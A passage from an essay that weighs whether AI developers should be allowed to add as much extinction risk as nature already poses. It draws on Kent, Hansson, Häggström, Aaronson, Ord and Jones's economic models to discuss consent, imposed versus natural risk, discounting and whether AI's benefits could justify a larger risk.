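The conclusion is that AI developers may add as much extinction risk as nature already poses, but no more. None of the premises gives a reason why a larger risk would be wrong, so they support permitting risk up to that limit better than they support prohibiting risk above it. The prohibition needs a further premise, such as that no benefit could justify a larger risk, which some economists dispute.

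### Whether the premises hold

If the natural extinction risk is one in a million per year, an AI industry that stayed at the ceiling forever would halve humanity's expected survival time. Defenders can reply that nobody plans to run today's AI industry for a million years. If AI added this risk for only one century, the expected loss would be about 100 years out of a million. The first premise therefore holds only if the risk is temporary, but the proposed ceiling has no end date.

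The lack of alarm is weak evidence that people accept the natural risk, because most have never seen an estimate of it. People who are calm about their own risk of death may also be less calm about a risk to everyone. A yearly risk of one in a million is tiny for an individual, whose chance of dying in a given year is nearly 1% on average. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites research suggesting that evolution should make people more averse to a risk they all share than to an equal risk that each faces separately, because survivors can make up for individual deaths by having children, but nobody can make up for extinction. Defenders of the limit could answer that even people who know the figures seldom worry about supervolcanoes. But the astronomers who knew most about asteroids responded to the danger by searching for them.

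The third premise has support from Kent himself. He complained that scientists chosen by the laboratories had judged the collider risks by their personal criteria, and he wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment. Otherwise, he warned, people might reasonably see a safety report as public relations. A natural ceiling would meet that demand, but so would any number that a legislature fixed in advance. A company could also have some influence on the natural figure by promoting the highest of the published estimates, which differ by many powers of ten. Defenders can still say that people with very different values might agree on the natural rate more easily than on a committee's number. That is possible, though Kent saw nothing close to a consensus for using the natural rate.

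Humanity's long survival shows that the natural extinction rate is low, but it doesn't show that adding to it is harmless. Doubling a rate of one in a million per year would have cut humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years from 82% to 67%. Humans would probably still have survived, as defenders of the natural limit can point out, but their risk of extinction over that period would have been 15 percentage points higher.

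In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) lists ten errors common in public debates about risk, including the "sheer size fallacy" and the "fallacy of naturalness". The natural ceiling can be criticized for both, since it permits a new risk because another risk is larger, and gives the larger risk special weight because it is natural.

### An industry that kills 10,000 people a year

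Kent gives the example of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the extra risk. Its managers plead that these deaths are "more or less lost in the noise", since practically everyone alive today will die within 120 years, most of them from natural causes. Kent expects the managers to get little sympathy. They would be right that the increase is small, because about 60 million people die worldwide each year and the industry would add only one death for every 6,000. But the number of natural deaths doesn't justify causing more.

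The example fits an AI industry at a ceiling of one in a million per year, or about 8,300 expected deaths a year. It fits the asteroid test less well, whose limit was one in a billion, or six expected deaths a year in a world of six billion. Many legal industries kill more members of the public than that, so supporters of a very low ceiling can say that Kent's figure overstates the deaths they would permit. Even so, an industry that killed six people a year would have to explain what it offered in return. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and governments permit it because people need to travel, not because heart disease kills more.

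A high background death rate can hide additional deaths without reducing their number. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer so rare that doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, so statisticians can detect the extra cases but can't tell which patients they are. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

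Such hidden effects can be large. Hansson writes that, as a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least 10% of the existing rate. For a disease that kills one person in ten, a chemical could therefore kill up to one more person in every 100 without anyone noticing. He objects to a 1996 statement in which the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, opposed estimating the risk from doses below 5,000 millirem a year on top of natural background. A dose of 5,000 millirem a year is about 21 times the world average background.

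An extinction risk at the natural level would be even harder to detect. The world would look the same with or without it until the catastrophe, and nobody would survive to compile the statistics afterwards.

### Suffering a risk and imposing one

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, argues that a risk is something people take, run or impose on others, not something that simply exists, and that it matters whether someone who wants to get rich gambles with their own life or a stranger's. He contrasts the noun "risk" with the verb "to risk". Experts tend to measure a risk as if it were an object with a size, while the public often asks whether anyone should be risking a disaster at all. An asteroid and an AI system might pose risks of equal size, but only the AI risk involves somebody risking other people's lives.

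He proposes that every person has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, one that holds unless something stronger overrides it. Outside exceptional cases, he would override it only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. People who expose someone he calls Ms Smith to a danger must give sufficient reasons for exposing her in particular, and showing that the danger is acceptable in general isn't enough. A good chance that AI will cure her illness might be such a reason, but the fact that an asteroid might also kill her is not.

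Defenders of the ceiling can object that ordinary life would stop if nobody could impose small risks, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson's exception can cover driving, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from roads. Applying the same exception to AI would require examining who benefits from AI, which the natural extinction rate does not measure.

Another reply is that the victims of an asteroid and the victims of an AI system would be equally dead, so the cause shouldn't matter. Someone who judges actions purely by their consequences might agree, but would also count the benefits of AI. They would allow a risk above the natural rate if the benefits were large enough, and forbid one below it if the benefits were small. So even if natural and imposed risks don't differ morally, that doesn't make the natural rate a limit.

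Hansson's view also counts against Kent's proposal that the limit on colliders should match policy on nuclear waste. Hansson calls the wish to judge every sector by one standard a "technocratic dream", because safety decisions are part of larger decisions in each field. Road safety, for example, is tied to town planning. Extinction may be an exception, since it would end every sector at once, but a limit taken from radiation policy still needs a defence, as does one taken from asteroids.

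### Consent when nobody can opt out

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family can say no, but the head of an AI company who takes a similar gamble with humanity has asked almost nobody.

Medicine's strict rule of informed consent lets each patient refuse, but it is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no project of this kind could go ahead, and Häggström thinks much of past technological progress would have been impossible too. Without a veto, though, some people would face a risk they hadn't agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither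 condition is met today.

A legislature could give a natural ceiling some democratic authority by voting for it, but a vote could give the same authority to a limit 1,000 times stricter. One country's vote also wouldn't represent the rest of the world. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's population, and children and future generations can't vote anywhere.

The usual answer to the objection that nobody consented to AI's risks is that inventors have never asked for permission. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the internet, and by what right anyone would now take AI away. The comparison is fair for most effects of AI but not for extinction, because people give or withhold their consent to an invention gradually. If it proves harmful, they can usually pass new laws, compensate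 victims or abandon the product, none of which would be possible after extinction.

Without some form of public consent, the decision falls to a few people. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that these will probably be political leaders and the heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks and who may feel that their competitors force them to gamble. A ceiling set by outsiders would at least limit what these people could decide for everyone else, which is a better argument for the proposal than any comparison with asteroids.

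### Whether people have accepted natural risks

Kent also objects that the asteroid test treats the danger from asteroids as either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate. In 2003 governments were already considering ways to reduce it. Since then astronomers have found most of the large near-Earth asteroids, and NASA has changed the path of a small one.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. Ord puts the extinction risk from asteroids and comets at one in 100 million per year, which comes to about 83 expected deaths a year. At $10 million each, preventing them would be worth about $830 million a year. NASA's next asteroid telescope will cost about twice that in total. This spending shows that people don't accept a danger from space just because it is natural. It isn't a measure of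 how much they care about extinction, because the telescope is meant mainly to find asteroids that could destroy a city.

Governments do almost nothing to stop supervolcanic eruptions, but nobody knows how to stop one, and living with a danger that one can't prevent isn't the same as accepting it. People who could reduce a risk but decide that doing so costs too much do accept it in a sense, but only at that price. A government that declines to spend $100 million on food stockpiles for each life saved hasn't agreed that companies may take lives for nothing. Applying this reasoning to AI would mean asking what it costs to make the technology safer and whether the improvement is worth the money.

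Defenders can fall back on the version of the rule that counts only natural risks people can't currently avoid. That version answers the objection about asteroid defence, but it lowers the limit whenever defences improve. Defenders would still have to explain why an unavoidable danger should entitle a company to create an avoidable one.

### Lasting security

Even a well-justified yearly limit may be wrong if it never changes. Ord wants humanity to reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe stays low enough that the total over the whole future is small. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of its history so far. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk to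 a budget that people must share carefully among all future generations.

A ceiling of one in a million per year allows AI to add about one in 10,000 per century. If the ceiling stayed there for the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, and AI used all of it, extinction would be practically certain. If regulators instead lowered it by a tenth each century, AI's total contribution over all time would be no more than about

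1/10,000 + 0.9/10,000 + 0.81/10,000 + … = 1/1,000

The starting level is the same, but the total stays small. Repeated risks make extinction almost certain only if they don't shrink fast enough. This also answers an argument in a LessWrong post. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept one extinction risk will find reasons to accept others until they die out, so they must refuse all such risks from now on.

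Defenders may say that no regulator can plan for a billion years and that a later generation can lower the limit. They could also point out that natural risk alone is too high to meet Ord's standard. At one in a million per year, it would almost certainly end the species within that billion years, so lasting security requires people to reduce natural risk too. A commenter on the LessWrong post goes further, arguing that success with advanced AI would make the world permanently safe, so the gamble wouldn't be one of an endless series. If that is right, a single risk well above the limit might be worth taking.

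### Aaronson's two per cent

Aaronson originally said he might accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. Elsewhere in the same essay he hoped that AI could help with climate change, war and other crises, and Häggström later presented this hope as part of the reason for the 2%.

A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 166 million expected deaths. That is a very great harm to accept in exchange for answers, however profound, and most of the people put at risk haven't said that they want them. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave a different argument. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher.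 Even before AI, he thought the chance of existential catastrophe within the coming century was much higher than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change, ecosystem collapse and other dangers. He favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution.

If both of Aaronson's estimates are right, and "saving humanity" means preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened, AI leaves the total risk roughly unchanged or lowers it. A limit set at the natural extinction risk would then forbid a technology that left people at least as safe overall. The argument is weakest on the size of the other dangers. The same LessWrong commenter thinks that literal extinction from anything except advanced AI is extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future, although disasters that set civilization back for millennia are not. On that view, AI could do little to reduce the risk of extinction from other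 causes, and most of Aaronson's case would have to rest on preventing collapse.

### What economic models would tolerate

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He chose the 1% purely for illustration. Society should keep using the AI as long as

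δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, since they have more to lose and need extra money less. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10.

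How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

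In another version, the whole extinction risk comes at once, and successful AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year forever. It may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that Jones finds worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
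|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited consumption would raise the 4.9% figure to only 7.1%, because rich people gain little from further wealth. Longer life makes a much greater difference, since it is the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. The lowest figure in the table still equals about 19,000 years of natural risk at one in a million per year.

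*The Economics of p(doom)* uses a similar method and finds a much lower acceptable risk. With growth of 30% a year, future welfare discounted at 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, the highest acceptable immediate extinction risk is about 0.28% (misprinted in the paper's text as 0.0028%). This limit rises to 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and falls to about one in 87,000, roughly the natural extinction risk over 12 years, at a risk aversion of 2.

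The very low figure depends on an odd assumption, implied by the model's results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the least a person needs to survive. People that rich would have almost nothing to gain from growth. If the multiple were 100, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 0.5% at a risk aversion of 2 and about 6% at 1.5. The model therefore gives little independent support for a limit near the natural rate.

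### Replies to the models

Jones acknowledges that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and their view would lower the acceptable risk.

The discount rate matters too. Under the assumptions that gave 0.28%, *The Economics of p(doom)* implies that even certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare 196 years ahead counts for only about 0.3% as much as welfare today. Anyone who thinks that people born in the 23rd century matter as much as people alive now will reject that result.

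Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in these models. In one of Jones's examples, with unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 3, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. But the only choice in the model is between taking the gamble now and never having the technology. If people could wait a century and then get the same longer lives more safely, they would lose very little by waiting, compared with a future that long.

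Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further. A forum post extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Its author found a coding error in August 2025 and reported that, after the correction, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Delaying AI could lead to many deaths among people alive today. If AI halved a death rate of 1%, it would prevent about 41 million deaths a year at the present population. A 0.5% chance of extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths, so a year's delay would have to reduce the extinction risk by more than half a percentage point to save more people than it lost. The break-even point is probably lower, because many of the people AI saved would be old and have fewer years left. Counting future generations would lower it much further.

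These figures are the basis for the most serious objection to a strict ceiling. Suppose an AI system had an extinction risk of one in 100,000 per year and halved the death rate. Its risk would be ten times a ceiling of one in a million, yet it would prevent 500 times as many deaths as it would be expected to cause. A rule that forbids such a system without considering the benefits is hard to defend. However, nobody has shown that any existing or planned AI system has either that level of risk or that benefit, and medical AI might deliver much of the benefit without the dangerous abilities.

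The models also represent the choice as a single decision for everyone. Jones notes that poor people, who gain most from extra consumption, would be more willing to gamble than rich people. Hansson rejects weighing total risks against total benefits, because this lets a gain to one person justify a danger to another. Extinction would kill everyone, but the gains beforehand may go mainly to the owners of AI companies. A fairer test would be whether the people with the least to gain would also have reason to accept the risk.

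### Credit for preventing natural disasters

AI might offset some of the extinction risk it adds by reducing natural risk, such as by helping astronomers find comets or helping farmers grow food after an eruption. But even if AI removed every natural hazard, it couldn't reduce the yearly risk of extinction by more than the natural rate. The table shows how long this protection would have to last to make up for a one-off AI risk.

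| One-off extinction risk from AI | If natural risk is 1 in a million per year | If natural risk is 1 in 100 million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 2% | 20,000 years | 2 million years |
| 10% | 105,000 years | 10.5 million years |

Even these periods are too short, because AI should get credit only for protection that people couldn't have achieved without it. Astronomers found most of the large asteroids without advanced AI, and about 99% of Ord's natural total comes from supervolcanoes, which AI may not be able to prevent.

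Valuing the risks in money leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million per life, an American should pay about $10 a year to remove the natural extinction risk. Jones calculates that the same person should pay $100,000, more than a year's average income, to avoid a single 1% risk from AI. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to make AI safer, even if future generations are given no value. Adding other existential risks to his model barely changes the result if those risks are small.

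AI could get much more credit for reducing dangers that people have created. If those dangers carried a 5% chance of extinction over a century and AI halved it, the credit would be 2.5 percentage points, 250 times the total natural risk for the same century. A regulator who wants to know whether AI makes humanity safer should count that. But the regulator would also have to subtract any risk AI adds by helping people build weapons, and companies would have an incentive to overstate the good their products do. The rule would then compare total extinction risk with AI to total risk without it, and the natural rate would hardly affect the result.

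### Limit, threshold and comparison

The natural ceiling doesn't fit either of the main ways of judging a risk if it is treated as a strict limit. Hansson's right depends on what each exposed person gains, while adding up consequences depends on the total gain, and either test might allow a project above the ceiling or forbid one below it. A government could still adopt the ceiling as a default that only strong public evidence and broad consent could overturn. It would have to defend the number as its own choice, lower it over time and explain why it hadn't picked a stricter one. Under those conditions the ceiling is reasonable, mainly because it takes the decision away from the companies.

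The natural rate is much less suitable as a threshold for negligible risk. Some risks are small enough to ignore. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, since even crossing a street probably has a greater chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. But one in a million per year is 24 powers of ten higher. The annual risk would have to be under about one in eight billion for expected deaths to fall below one a year. Above that level, cheap safety measures could still be well worth their cost.

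The comparison is best used to judge scale, because that use doesn't depend on any view about which risks people may impose. It shows that asteroids and volcanoes are far too small a danger to justify hurrying AI. The comparison is misleading when a company uses it to reassure people. A company could truthfully call an AI system with a yearly extinction risk of one in two million safer than nature, even though the expected death toll would be about 4,150 a year.
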